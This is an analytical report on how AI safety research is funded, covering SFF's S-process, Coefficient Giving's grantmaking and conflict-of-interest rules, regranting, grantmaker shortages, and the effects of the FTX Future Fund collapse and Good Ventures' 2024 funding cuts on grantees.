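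Actual grant rounds show the same preference for enthusiasm. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) warns readers not to treat the grants as the group's average opinion. The Charter Cities Institute received a $119,000 recommendation that year even though two recommenders publicly disendorsed it. In 2025, 30 of the 88 listed recommendations came entirely from a single track.

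SFF also uses an artificial recommender that averages all the recommenders' curves. In the example, it would give everything to the laboratory. In 2025 it directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the round, including $676,000 of FAR.AI's $919,000 and $431,000 of the Centre for the Governance of AI's $756,000. Many recommenders probably thought these two groups were fairly good, but few ranked them first.

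The S-process can help an outsider whom a committee would have rejected, because one enthusiastic recommender is enough to get a grant. For the same reason, it can help an insider who has one good friend among the recommenders. The Long-Term Future Fund worked more like a committee in its early days. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) explains that its managers combined independent votes with discussion aimed at consensus.

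Getting into the round is harder than one would expect from the method. An applicant is guaranteed an evaluation only after winning approval for a "speculation grant", a fast grant from one of several people to whom SFF has given a budget. Chen, who had applied on Manifund's behalf, called the application the most complicated he had ever seen, and Habryka said that somebody could lose a grant by forgetting one part. An applicant with a friend who has filled in the forms before has an obvious advantage.

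The organisers' rules also affect where the money goes. Habryka said that in 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) stopped giving speculation grants to advocacy organisations, which by his rough estimate delayed $3 million to $10 million for about 25 groups. SFF says its algorithm also gives a boost to applicants who accept part of their money as a matching pledge. This arrangement is better for groups that already know other donors.

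### One donor, several names

Both funders' money can reach a researcher under someone else's name. Coefficient Giving usually sends its grant recommendations to a partner, such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the National Philanthropic Trust, which does the legal checks and pays the grantee. A grantee's records may therefore name a large, neutral-sounding foundation even when Coefficient Giving's staff chose the grant and Good Ventures supplied the money.

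With regranting, the intermediary also chooses who gets the money. FAR.AI has a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy to distribute to other researchers. The recipients listed on its *Grantmaking* page include Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley, who wants to explain how AI systems make superhuman decisions in games such as chess and Go. A tally by recipient would put Tomlin's grant under universities and a tally by immediate donor would put it under FAR.AI, so neither would show Open Philanthropy as the source of the money.

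Tallinn's money takes similar routes. In 2024 SFF recommended $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, $522,000 for Longview Philanthropy and $90,000 for Manifund, all of which make or advise on grants. These recommendations totalled $1.1 million, or 6% of the round. The Centre for Effective Altruism's American charity was to receive the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's share, so a researcher funded this way could be three organisations away from Tallinn. Some of the money may have paid for salaries, since SFF gave it as general support.

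In 2023 the Lightspeed Grants programme ran alongside the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) own round. According to SFF, the two had different recommenders and similar applicants, but Tallinn was the largest funder of both. A researcher who applied to both was therefore assessed by different people, but the two sources of money were not independent.

Regranting can be useful because staff who handle $50 million grants have little time for a student who needs $20,000, while someone closer to her work may know whether she is any good. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been an SFF recommender three times, argues that people should give where they have local knowledge, because they can spot good work that big donors overlook. But if donors pick their regrantors from the EA network, the regrantors' local knowledge will be mostly about people in that network.

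A funder can also influence where other donors give. Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* offers other donors a regular list of vetted recommendations, which they can fund directly. After Tallinn had spent his 2025 budget, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publicly listed other promising applicants in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). These lists save donors a lot of work and bring in money that might otherwise go elsewhere. But three donors who follow the same list are less independent than they look, and a group that Coefficient Giving's staff dislike may lose several possible donors at once.

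### How the network formed

The early field was tiny. In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. That annual amount was about as large as one estimate of all AI safety spending that year. Most foundations had no programme that AI safety work would fit into.

Effective altruists judge causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, and this test led them to AI safety. AI risk looked enormously important to anyone who thought it might kill everybody, and hardly any donors were funding work on it. The case was weakest on tractability, because nobody knew whether research done in 2015 would be useful for the AI systems of 2030.

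Donors who apply the neglectedness test look for fields with few other funders, so they often become the biggest funder in the fields they enter. Coefficient Giving would have dominated AI safety funding for a while even if its staff had known nobody in the field.

Toner writes that Open Philanthropy used the test to select causes, studying many of them briefly and then a few in depth. It could have applied the same test to each organisation, but staff thought this would take too long and relied on the informal judgement of whoever knew the field best. Open Philanthropy therefore chose AI safety as a cause more systematically than it chose which AI safety organisations to fund.

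People inside the network also helped change the funders' minds. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and declined to recommend it. By 2016 he had come to take risks from AI much more seriously and to think better of the effective-altruist community. His early criticism makes it less likely that he was looking for an excuse to fund friends.

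Some of the early money came from outside effective altruism. Elon Musk's $10 million paid for most of the Future of Life Institute's first research grants, which Toner describes as the first dedicated round of academic grants in the field. Open Philanthropy added money to fill gaps in a field with hardly any institutions. Unlike Musk, Open Philanthropy kept making AI safety grants every year and built up a staff to do it.

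The rich donors behind the network had to find someone they could trust with their money. Habryka told Chen that most wealthy people can do this only by hiring someone they already know well, because a stranger might waste the money or quietly keep some of it. He thinks GiveWell won Dustin Moskovitz's trust in a better way, by publishing its reasoning so that donors could check it. He also thinks Coefficient Giving has largely given up that practice. If he is right, Moskovitz's connection to the network began with openness but now depends more on personal trust.

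Training also helped keep the money in one network. Effective altruists gave career advice to students who wanted to do good, and 80,000 Hours told many of them to consider AI safety. Open Philanthropy then paid for the courses that taught them about the field and the mentoring programmes where they first did research. According to Coefficient Giving, some people whose studies or career changes Open Philanthropy funded went on to start research organisations. They had learned the field from its grantees, so they already knew whom to ask when they needed a grant.

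Grantmakers come through the same route. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, was an SFF recommender in 2024. BlueDot Impact both trains people and funds them. Coefficient Giving has hired some of its grantmakers straight from university. Its staff gave four examples of people who had done well after being hired early in their careers, and a commenter pointed out that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford.

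In 2021, Mowshowitz was one of six recommenders giving out $9.6 million for SFF, and he thought most of it went to organisations with effective-altruist branding in their applications. SFF had no formal connection to the movement, and Mowshowitz doesn't consider himself an effective altruist, though he has many friends who do.

He gave three reasons why insiders did well. They knew about the fund and what it wanted. The recommenders had little time, so they relied on their existing opinions of people or on the opinion of a trusted acquaintance. Recognisable effective-altruist projects also felt safe, because their founders would probably avoid embarrassing everyone else.

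The much smaller branded share of SFF's 2025 round doesn't show that the network's influence had collapsed. Mowshowitz used a broader definition of branded groups, which included Lightcone. Recommenders can also know a founder's reputation without seeing "effective altruism" on an application.

### Ties between givers and receivers

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI is the best-known case of close personal ties between funder and grantee. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as its head, Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, and he joined OpenAI's board as part of the deal.

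None of this proves that the relationships caused the grant. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money. Even a funder with no friends at a leading AI laboratory might have thought a board seat there was worth $30 million, though it is hard to imagine a stranger getting the same offer.

Coefficient Giving now acknowledges that many of its staff have close personal ties to the communities it funds. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires investigators to keep a list of relationships that might overlap with their grants and to update it at least once a year. The list covers relatives, romantic partners, close friends, past employers, mentors and anyone who supports them financially.

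The legal team then decides how to handle each conflict. It may tell the investigator to inform the other approvers, bring in an independent reviewer or drop the case. The organisation also discourages staff from sitting on grantees' boards and suggests they act as observers instead. It still allows board seats under certain conditions, so Karnofsky's would not be automatically forbidden today.

These rules are reasonable, but outsiders can't see how well they work. Staff report their conflicts to managers and lawyers, and the public version of the policy includes no cases or count of how often investigators had to step aside. Alexander Berger's disclosure that his wife works at MATS, a longstanding grantee, is useful partly because readers would not otherwise have known. By 2017, Open Philanthropy no longer wrote about every grant in detail, so such disclosures have fewer places to appear.

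SFF's rules are stricter in one respect. In 2021, recommenders declared their conflicts of interest and the group voted on them. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but could not fund it or otherwise join the discussion.

Under the S-process, such a rule can cost applicants money if they are friends with someone who would have supported them. If Alice in the earlier example had to recuse herself from the training course, it would lose its only supporter and get nothing. Mowshowitz had to recuse himself from Lightcone in 2021 and believed this cost Lightcone a decent amount of money, since he would have funded it.

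When a recommender is recused from funding his own organization, his colleagues can still fund it. In 2024 SFF recommended $33,000 for the Balsa Policy Institute, a small think tank that Mowshowitz founded. All of it came from the freedom track, which had only three recommenders including him. If the 2021 rule still applied, the other two must have provided the money. They may well have thought Balsa deserved it, and $33,000 is a small sum, but even with a recusal rule, recommenders still know when they are judging a colleague's organization.

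People also move between funders and the organisations they fund. Toner left Open Philanthropy and later worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy funds. Ajeya Cotra went from Coefficient Giving to METR. Habryka and Beth Barnes were both SFF recommenders in 2021. In 2025, SFF recommended $1.3 million for Habryka's organisation, Lightcone, and $548,000 for Barnes's, METR.

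Small fields often work like this. University scientists review each other's grant applications, and an evaluator who had never worked on AI safety would make more mistakes. Conflict-of-interest rules deal fairly well with spouses and close friends. They do much less about the wider problem that grantmakers and grantees have read the same essays and believe the same things about AI, because grantmakers don't have to declare that an applicant agrees with them.

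### Too few people to give the money away

Staff at Coefficient Giving say that the field's worst bottleneck is a shortage of people who can judge grants. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that there are 30 to 60 such people in the world. The main funders gave $566 million in 2025, which is $9 million to $19 million per person. The $1.85 billion expected for 2026 would be $31 million to $62 million per person.

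Coefficient Giving's recruiters gave similar figures in May 2026, telling candidates that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. They also said that the team often hired fewer people than planned, and that the unspent money would then usually sit in an account for another year. Julian Hazell and the recruiters wanted people to apply for jobs, so they had a reason to make the shortage sound serious.

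A shortage like this helps known applicants even if every grantmaker is fair. Suppose renewing a $5 million grant takes 40 hours of staff time, and investigating an unknown group that wants $250,000 takes 80. The renewal distributes $125,000 per hour of staff time, and the new grant distributes about $3,100. The new group would have to do 40 times as much good per dollar to be an equally good use of the grantmaker's time.

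FAR.AI, for example, says on its *Grantmaking* page that it can consider only researchers whom experts have nominated, because it doesn't have enough people to evaluate anyone else. It says it plans to open applications to the public later. Until it does, a researcher who knows none of those experts has no chance of a grant, however good her work is.

Time pressure affected SFF in a similar way. In 2021 its recommenders investigated only some of the applicants, and usually only one of them looked into any given group. A few applicants got grants of six or seven figures after very little research. Relying on reputation takes less time than doing research, and recommenders are more likely to know the reputations of people in the network.

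Scott Alexander, a blogger who was an SFF recommender in 2024, doubted that the shortage was as bad as Coefficient Giving claimed. He pointed out that SFF hires people temporarily, gives them a month or two and moves millions of dollars. He also named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. If giving money to good organisations is that easy, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it with the staff it has.

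Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving answered that some grantees wanted a smaller share of their money to come from his organisation. He said some had received money recently and staff couldn't keep checking whether they needed more, while others were waiting in the queue. He also expected his new colleagues to spend most of their time developing strategy and creating organisations, which takes far longer than answering applications.

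This answer is plausible, but it means part of the shortage comes from a choice. A funder that spends its time designing new organisations has less time for strangers with their own ideas. Alexander's five examples don't help strangers much either, since all are well known in the field and Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of them. If Coefficient Giving had followed his advice, the money would have moved faster but probably stayed in the same network.

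### Early entry, good judgement or favouritism?

The network may receive its share of the money for historical reasons, because its groups are better, or because funders are generous to their friends. All three explanations are probably true to some degree, but each would produce a different pattern in the grant records.

If the network gets most of the money simply because it arrived first, its share should be larger among long-standing grantees than among first-time ones. Nobody seems to have published that comparison, but Coefficient Giving's largest grants offer a hint. Two new organisations, Resolution and Jacob Tsimerman's institute, account for 46% of the $372 million in its seven publicised grants. Past grants can't explain that money, and neither founder came from an effective-altruist organisation.

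SFF doesn't seem to favour the same applicants out of habit either. The four with the largest recommendations in 2024 were the Center for AI Safety, its advocacy arm, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and MATS. Their combined total fell from $4.5 million to $1.9 million in 2025, while the whole round grew by 81%. They may have asked for less or found other donors, but past favourites clearly don't get more money automatically each year.

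Effective altruists' early entry into AI safety funding is still the best explanation of how the pattern began. They could hardly have crowded out other safety donors in 2015, because so few existed. Early entry explains less of the pattern each year, now that Coefficient Giving has enough money to fund nearly anyone it likes.

If the funders are simply good judges, people with no ties to the network should often reach the same conclusions. Sometimes they do. Schmidt Sciences joined Coefficient Giving in supporting FAR.AI, and the UK AI Security Institute took up Redwood's work on AI control. But the institute has hired people who came through the network's training programmes, and an outside donor may take Coefficient Giving's support as a sign of quality, so a blind review would be a more convincing test.

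The network's own funders also disagree with each other. Muehlhauser said he had specific information that made him pessimistic about some of SFF's choices. Coefficient Giving concedes that it was slow to notice how useful technical safety research had become, and it was glad the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some. These differences count against the idea that a single clique makes all the decisions. Coefficient Giving's delay also shows that the biggest funder can miss good work for a while, although here another funder with links to the network spotted it.

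If evaluators favour people they know, those applicants will do better than equally good applicants who are strangers to them. SFF's rounds are close to an experiment on this, because the recommenders change from year to year and were chosen partly by chance. If an organisation gets more money whenever a recommender knows its leaders, and its work hasn't changed, favouritism becomes more likely.

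MIRI's funding shows how hard it is to interpret a single case. SFF recommended $54,000 for MIRI in 2024 and $1.6 million in 2025. Two of MIRI's leaders were recommenders in 2025, but nearly all the money came from the freedom track, which they were not on. New evaluators on that track explain at most part of the increase, because Mowshowitz and Nell Watson were on it in both years. MIRI may have asked for much more in 2025, or its leaders may have made a good case for their kind of work in the joint discussions.

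The fairness track mattered even more to universities in 2024 than in 2025. SFF recommended about $1.2 million directly to universities in 2024, or 6.5% of the round, and the fairness recommenders accounted for 92% of that. In 2025 the fairness track directed a smaller share of the total, and the share going directly to universities fell to 1.7%.

That still doesn't prove favouritism, because the fairness recommenders may have been the only ones who cared about the problems those professors studied, or who knew enough to judge their work. Knowing an applicant gives an evaluator better information about her and a motive to be kind to her, and both raise her chances of a grant.

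Only later results can separate recommenders' kindness towards people they know from their better information about them. If SFF tracked how its applicants did, it could use the conflicts of interest that recommenders already declare to compare acquaintances with strangers. If acquaintances did worse than strangers after getting a grant, that would suggest kindness rather than better information.

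## What happened to grantees when a large funder collapsed or withdrew?

Grantees in the EA network have lost a large funder twice since 2022. The FTX Future Fund collapsed in November 2022 along with the company that paid for it, and in 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding certain kinds of work although it still had plenty of money. Most grantees that have described the aftermath survived, but some had to give money back, and several replaced a long-standing funder with pledges that expire at the end of 2026.

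### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund gave away money from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. It opened in February 2022 and closed nine months later, when FTX went bankrupt. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts the fund's AI safety grants at $20 million from February to June. McAleese's own estimate from the fund's grants database is $32 million by the start of August, so the fund seems to have awarded another $12 million between June and August. For comparison, Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety in all of 2023.

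The larger total probably overstates what grantees received. McAleese warns that FTX may have failed before paying many of the grants in the database. He left out grants after 1 August because many of those recipients had to return the money to FTX's bankruptcy estate.

A few awards made up much of the $32 million total. Ought got $5 million to build Elicit, an AI research tool, and Lionel Levine at Cornell got $1.5 million for alignment theory. Those two awards account for a fifth of the total. The fund also made small awards, such as $30,000 for prizes at a computer vision conference.

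### What the estate wanted back

Grantees paid before the August cut-off still faced some risk of having to return the money. According to court filings, the estate tried to recover about $4.9 million from the Center for Applied Rationality, a rationalist charity that owned Lightcone's property in Berkeley. FTX had sent $2 million of that in March 2022, eight months before the bankruptcy.

In October 2023 the FTX estate asked for information about $6.5 million that FTX had paid to the Center for AI Safety, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*. A charity that receives such a request would be rash to spend what remains of the grant, even though the request isn't a demand for repayment.

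Effective Ventures, then the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism, settled. Its British charity took independent legal advice and returned $4,246,503, according to a Charity Commission report quoted in *Habryka's quick takes*. Its American charity also agreed to a settlement, which at that point still needed court approval.

Returning a grant can hurt a charity more than never getting it. Suppose a group receives $1 million, spends $800,000 on salaries and then has to return the full million. It needs $800,000 from new donors to make the repayment, and those donors would be paying for work already finished.

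Even grantees who never heard from the estate had to wait two years to be fairly sure they could keep their money. The deadline for new claims passed in November 2024, apparently without an extension, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a post on the effective-altruist forum. The estate could still pursue anyone it had already sued, or anyone who had signed an agreement to pause the deadline during negotiations, but a demand letter alone did not pause it. The post advises grantees to check their cases with a lawyer.

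### How far other funders filled the gap

Some grantees found new money within months. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $4 million in April 2023, five months after FTX's bankruptcy. AI Impacts, a small research group, had received $250,000 from the Future Fund for a survey on when AI will outperform people, and it got $341,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2023. These grants may not have been meant as replacements.

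Across the field, other funders replaced only part of the lost money. SFF's giving rose from about $18 million in 2022 to $33 million in 2023. Even if every extra dollar had gone to AI safety, the increase would have covered less than half of what the Future Fund had awarded in six months. Small projects also had trouble. In September 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund expected to be short by about $450,000 a month, though partly because Open Philanthropy was changing how it supported the fund.

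People in the network had also planned around grants that the Future Fund had not yet made. Some had expected it to provide several hundred million dollars a year across all causes. Losing that prospect may have led people to cancel projects or turn down jobs, but these effects are much harder to trace than a missing payment.

After FTX collapsed, Lightcone closed its shared Berkeley offices for people working on AI risk, but it might have done so even if it had kept its funding. In a passage reproduced in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, Lightcone's leader says he had doubted the strategy even before FTX failed. The scandal made him less sure that helping the AI risk community grow was good for the world.

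### Good Ventures changes its mind

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said it had expanded too quickly and its leaders didn't have the time or energy to engage with so many kinds of work. Good Ventures said the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It also admitted that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good.

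Open Philanthropy had planned to give away about $700 million in 2023. If Good Ventures gave roughly that much, the cuts came to at most $35 million a year across all causes. Neither organisation published a list of the cuts. Grantees and donors pieced one together in online comments, which named areas including wild animals, farmed shrimp and insects, and digital minds.

Berger (2024), in *An update from Good Ventures*, apologised to grantees for the surprise and called heavy reliance on one funder "a structural risk", especially in work on global catastrophes. Dustin Moskovitz then spent hours answering comments under the post. He said that every area he funded took up his attention and political influence as well as his money, and caused him stress, and that he wanted to save more of his capacity for AI safety. For example, he had thought about insect welfare for a long time without being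 convinced, and preferred that someone who felt strongly about it take over.

Moskovitz said that "PR risk" was too narrow a description of his concerns, though many commenters concluded that he was worried about bad publicity, and he had seemed to agree with one version of this before taking it back. He had disagreed with the results of grants too often to trust Open Philanthropy's judgement by default. He also disliked the rationalists' habit of judging an idea separately from the person who holds it, which he thought made room for people with fringe views. "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore," he wrote, even if funding it seemed to do good on balance.

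Moskovitz had once suggested endowing an independent organisation to distance himself from such grants. Staff told him that critics would blame him anyway, and he came to agree. In San Francisco, people blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney he hadn't voted for. The only connection was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that later backed Boudin.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, was the most persistent critic in the discussion. He argued that Good Ventures was blacklisting certain methods and associations, since Lightcone plainly worked on AI safety and had still lost its funding. Moskovitz replied that he couldn't know every grantee, so he had needed to cut in "broad strokes". In an interview introduced in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025), Habryka said the change happened between mid-2023 and early 2024,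 when he thinks Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation. Habryka was hardly neutral, having lost a major funder, but Moskovitz's own comments support much of his account of how broad the cuts were.

### Who lost money, and what they did next

The best record of the losses is *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, a forum discussion from late 2024. Most of the groups that replied work on animal welfare. The table also includes Lightcone, the clearest example from AI safety.

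| Grantee | What it lost | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Wild Animal Initiative | Support for research on wild animals | The Navigation Fund, through 2026 |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | A funder that supplied 80–90% of its money | The Navigation Fund, through 2026 |
| Rethink Priorities | Support for work on invertebrates and wild animals, and probably digital minds | The Navigation Fund for insect work, through 2026; little secure money for the rest |
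| Scientists studying insect welfare | Research grants | Part of the money, through the new Arthropoda Foundation |
| Leaf | Funding for work with high-school students | No new funder by late 2024 |
| Lightcone | All Good Ventures money | SFF and donations from the public |

Leaf's case may not belong with the others. Open Philanthropy had adopted a policy against community-building grants aimed at minors, and Leaf said the policy only partly explained why it was short of money.

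The Navigation Fund, Jed McCaleb's foundation, committed new funding to three of the groups within a few months. Shrimp Welfare Project still had an Open Philanthropy grant that ran to the end of 2025, so the new commitment extended its funding by one year. None of the groups in the discussion reported closing, but a group that had already closed would be less likely to reply.

Habryka had predicted that the cuts would put off donors such as McCaleb, Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, who he thought had been drawn to the network by its stranger ideas. So far he looks wrong about McCaleb and Tallinn. McCaleb's foundation stepped in to fund some of the strangest work on the list, and Tallinn kept SFF's giving roughly level.

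Lightcone had a harder time. Around April 2023, after six months of delays, Open Philanthropy told Lightcone that the website LessWrong was the only one of its projects it would fund. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped accepting any recommendations to fund Lightcone. Pollock, in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, quotes Lightcone's statement that most Open Philanthropy staff working on AI safety still thought LessWrong "very much worth funding". Of Lightcone's three biggest funders, only SFF remained. The other one it had lost was presumably the FTX Future Fund.

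By late 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and expected to spend $3 million over the next year. It appealed to the public and by 19 January 2025 had raised over $2.1 million, enough to stay open but well short of its goal. It had also put off until 2025 a $1 million interest payment on Lighthaven, its conference centre in Berkeley.

A year later Lightcone was fundraising again. It needed about $2 million for 2026 and expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. The counter on Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1,457,155, although that may leave out gifts made in other ways. Lightcone was still operating in July 2026, when it launched the Lightcone Commons grant round. Moskovitz's tentative gift to that round was for its grantees and did not renew Lightcone's old funding.

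The effect on right-of-centre policy groups is harder to establish. Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund anyone even close to the right of centre in American politics. One commenter replied only "This is false." Others found three grants for immigration work to the Niskanen Center, which grew out of the libertarian movement, and a 2021 grant for criminal justice reform to a centre at the American Conservative Union. These grants show that Open Philanthropy had once been willing to fund such groups, but they were unrelated to AI and are weak evidence of its policy after June 2024.

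Nobody in the discussion named a right-of-centre AI group that had lost a grant. But Berger wrote in an update on 1 October 2025 that Good Ventures was now open, case by case, to "a wider range of recommendations in right-of-center AI policy", which implies that it had been turning some down. Good Ventures may mostly have refused new grants, in which case the groups affected had no existing grant to lose.

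The same update reopened funding for digital minds, about 16 months after Good Ventures had ruled it out. A researcher whose salary ends usually can't wait that long for a donor to reconsider.

### What happens now to work that Good Ventures declines

Coefficient Giving now tries to find other donors for good projects that Good Ventures won't fund. In 2024 one anonymous commenter claimed that staff had been told to stop working on the abandoned areas altogether. Berger replied that his organisation was already open to funding those areas if a new partner appeared, and that it would put more work into finding partners.

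It has since done so. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* describes supporting other donors as a major change of direction and reports "a surprising degree of early success". Coefficient Giving later hired Joe Huston to run its advisory work and expand its service for major philanthropists. It also refers donors to Longview Philanthropy's fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which both choose grants independently.

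In October 2025 Coefficient Giving told potential donors that it could typically find them AI safety grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. This was part of a pitch, and the article doesn't show how staff arrived at the range. The reasoning makes sense, though, because when the largest donor refuses to fund a good project for reasons unrelated to its quality, another donor can fund it without having to outbid anyone.

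Some of the advantage comes from grantees that Good Ventures does support. If a group wants no more than half of its income to come from Good Ventures, each dollar from another donor lets it accept one more dollar from Good Ventures, so the other donor's gift is worth up to twice as much. This doesn't apply to groups that Good Ventures has ruled out funding.

According to Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser*, for example, Longview and Coefficient Giving had both evaluated Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, and were recommending it to donors in their networks. This doesn't imply that Good Ventures had turned Forethought down, since Coefficient Giving also helps groups that just want more donors. Coefficient Giving's total for other donors' money covers all its causes, so it doesn't show how much went to AI work that Good Ventures had declined.

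Habryka doubted that this arrangement could make new donors independent. He thought staff would still worry about how a grant might reflect on Moskovitz, even if someone else paid for it. He suggested that if a donor with more than about $200 million appeared, some staff should leave and set up a separate organisation. Moskovitz hoped that more donors would reduce his influence, and said he would be happy to expand Open Philanthropy's board or step down from it.

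### Insolvency compared with a change of mind

The FTX collapse was worse for grantees in most ways than Good Ventures' withdrawal. It came without warning, hit every grantee at once and put past grants in doubt. Good Ventures let grantees keep their existing grants, at least one of which had 18 months left. Because Good Ventures cut particular kinds of work, sympathetic donors also had a fairly clear idea of what needed funding, although a published list of the cuts would have helped them.

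Good Ventures' change of mind left grantees with fewer alternatives than FTX's collapse did. After FTX failed, a good AI safety group could still apply to Open Philanthropy, which was richer than the Future Fund had ever been in practice. When Good Ventures ruled out Lightcone, there was no larger donor to turn to, and impressing Open Philanthropy's staff didn't help because they couldn't overrule the people whose money it was. A group's risk therefore depends on how many people can independently decide to fund it, and a funder with 50 grantmakers may count as only one decision-maker if all its money comes from one donor.

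Field-wide totals don't show this kind of risk. If a donor provides 70% of a field's money and cuts 5% of its grants, the field loses 3.5% of its income, which other donors can probably replace. But a group that loses its grant from that donor could lose 85% of its budget, if that is the share the donor provided.

These two cases are a small sample, and they are connected. Moskovitz wrote that FTX's arrival had felt like the start of a field with many donors, and that he became "quite fixated" on the problem once FTX was gone. The scandal also made his position less comfortable because outsiders saw him as another follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview. FTX's collapse probably made the second funder more likely to withdraw from some areas. Both events affected Lightcone, so its experience shouldn't count as two separate pieces of evidence.

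The FTX case was also unusual because of the fraud. If an honest donor's investments crashed, grantees would lose future grants but would have much less reason to fear having to return past ones. Neither case involved that kind of loss, which matters for a field whose donors increasingly hold shares in AI companies.

Neither case shows what would happen if Good Ventures stopped funding AI safety altogether. The FTX Future Fund was a newcomer, and the 2024 cuts were a small part of Good Ventures' budget. If Coefficient Giving had given nothing to AI safety in 2025, the other main funders would have had to give 3.6 times what they gave to keep the total the same. On the forecasts for 2026, they would have to give about 2.2 times as much as expected, assuming the OpenAI Foundation and the other new donors give as much as Manifund expects.

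## Does reliance on a few funders distort research or silence critics?

Reliance on one large funder has probably delayed some useful AI safety research and made some people less outspoken. Coefficient Giving has admitted to a blind spot, and its grant totals give a rough idea of the size. The evidence that critics keep quiet is testimony, much of it anonymous. Nobody seems to have measured whether money for extinction risk crowds out work on present harms, so that claim is mostly theoretical. The most interesting argument for having few funders is also theoretical.

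### When the main funder is wrong

In the textbook example of a monopsony, an employer with no rivals gains by hiring fewer people than competing employers would. Suppose a funder values each safety researcher's work at $150,000 a year. Five researchers are available, and the lowest salaries they would accept are $60,000, $80,000, $100,000, $120,000 and $140,000. If several funders competed, all five would get jobs. But a lone funder who has to pay everyone the same salary would stop at three, paying each $100,000, for a total of $300,000. To attract the fourth, the funder would have to raise everyone to $120,000, for a total of $480,000. Hiring the fourth researcher would therefore cost an extra $180,000, more than the funder thinks the work is worth.

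This version of the argument doesn't apply well to AI safety. AI companies want the same researchers, so a funder that held salaries down would lose them. Resolution gets all its money from Coefficient Giving and still plans to pay well above the usual non-profit rates. Coefficient Giving also has trouble giving its money away fast enough, so it has little reason to keep salaries low.

A dominant funder has more power over which ideas get tried. If a field's only funder is competent but wrongly rejects 30% of good projects, those projects get no money. If there are two such funders and they make their mistakes independently, only 9% of good projects get no money, because both funders have to reject the same project.

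Coefficient Giving made a mistake of this kind when it was slow to expand its technical safety grants. In October 2025 it described itself as "playing catch-up" and said that other funders could correct its blind spots. The admission was useful to it because it was trying to attract other donors at the time. But it also wanted those donors to trust its advice, so it had no obvious reason to invent a mistake.

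A small funder can recognize neglected work years before a large one does and still have too little money to support much of it. Coefficient Giving's funding for technical safety, security and field-building rose by $183 million between 2024 and 2025. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which had been making technical grants earlier, gave about $15 million in 2025. Even if it had spent all of that on the work Coefficient Giving was neglecting, it could have covered only about a twelfth of the increase. Some of the increase probably had causes other than correcting that neglect, such as a larger supply of good applicants.

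Extra funders also help less if they all think alike. Suppose half of the mistakes in the earlier example come from beliefs that every funder shares. A second funder would then reduce the share of good projects that go unfunded from 30% to about 18%, and even twenty funders couldn't reduce it below 15%.

This is a reason to worry about the network as well as its biggest member. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities. They avoided academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) raises concerns about the field's heavy reliance on trust and reputation. It proposes a code requiring researchers to share their materials and document their tests so that outsiders could challenge the results. That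 would catch some errors in funded research but would not help projects that every funder turned down.

### Fear of losing a grant

The best-known allegation of pressure on critics concerns "Democratising Risk", a 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. Kemp worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Cremer was later a student at Oxford. According to Critiques of EA's podcast episode *Democratizing Risk and EA with Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp* (2023), Cremer and Kemp argued that one school of thought, which they called the "techno-utopian approach", dominates the study of existential risk. They said it doesn't represent the public's values and might make a catastrophe more likely. They also argued that people reasonably disagree about which risks are worth taking, so a fair political process should settle the matter.

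Cremer described the reaction in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), an essay for Vox. Some effective altruists urged the pair not to publish because they thought the paper could prevent vital donations and that the pair's academic institutions might disappear. Others complained about the word "elitist" or said that the paper wasn't "loving enough". The pair spent months defending the paper.

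In her account, the warnings came from other effective altruists who were guessing what donors would do. That is good evidence that people in the field were afraid of donors, but it doesn't show that a donor punished anyone. Kemp, one of the field's best-known critics, was still at the Cambridge centre in October 2022, when MIT Technology Review interviewed him for *Inside effective altruism* (2022). Jaan Tallinn, one of the field's biggest donors, had co-founded that centre.

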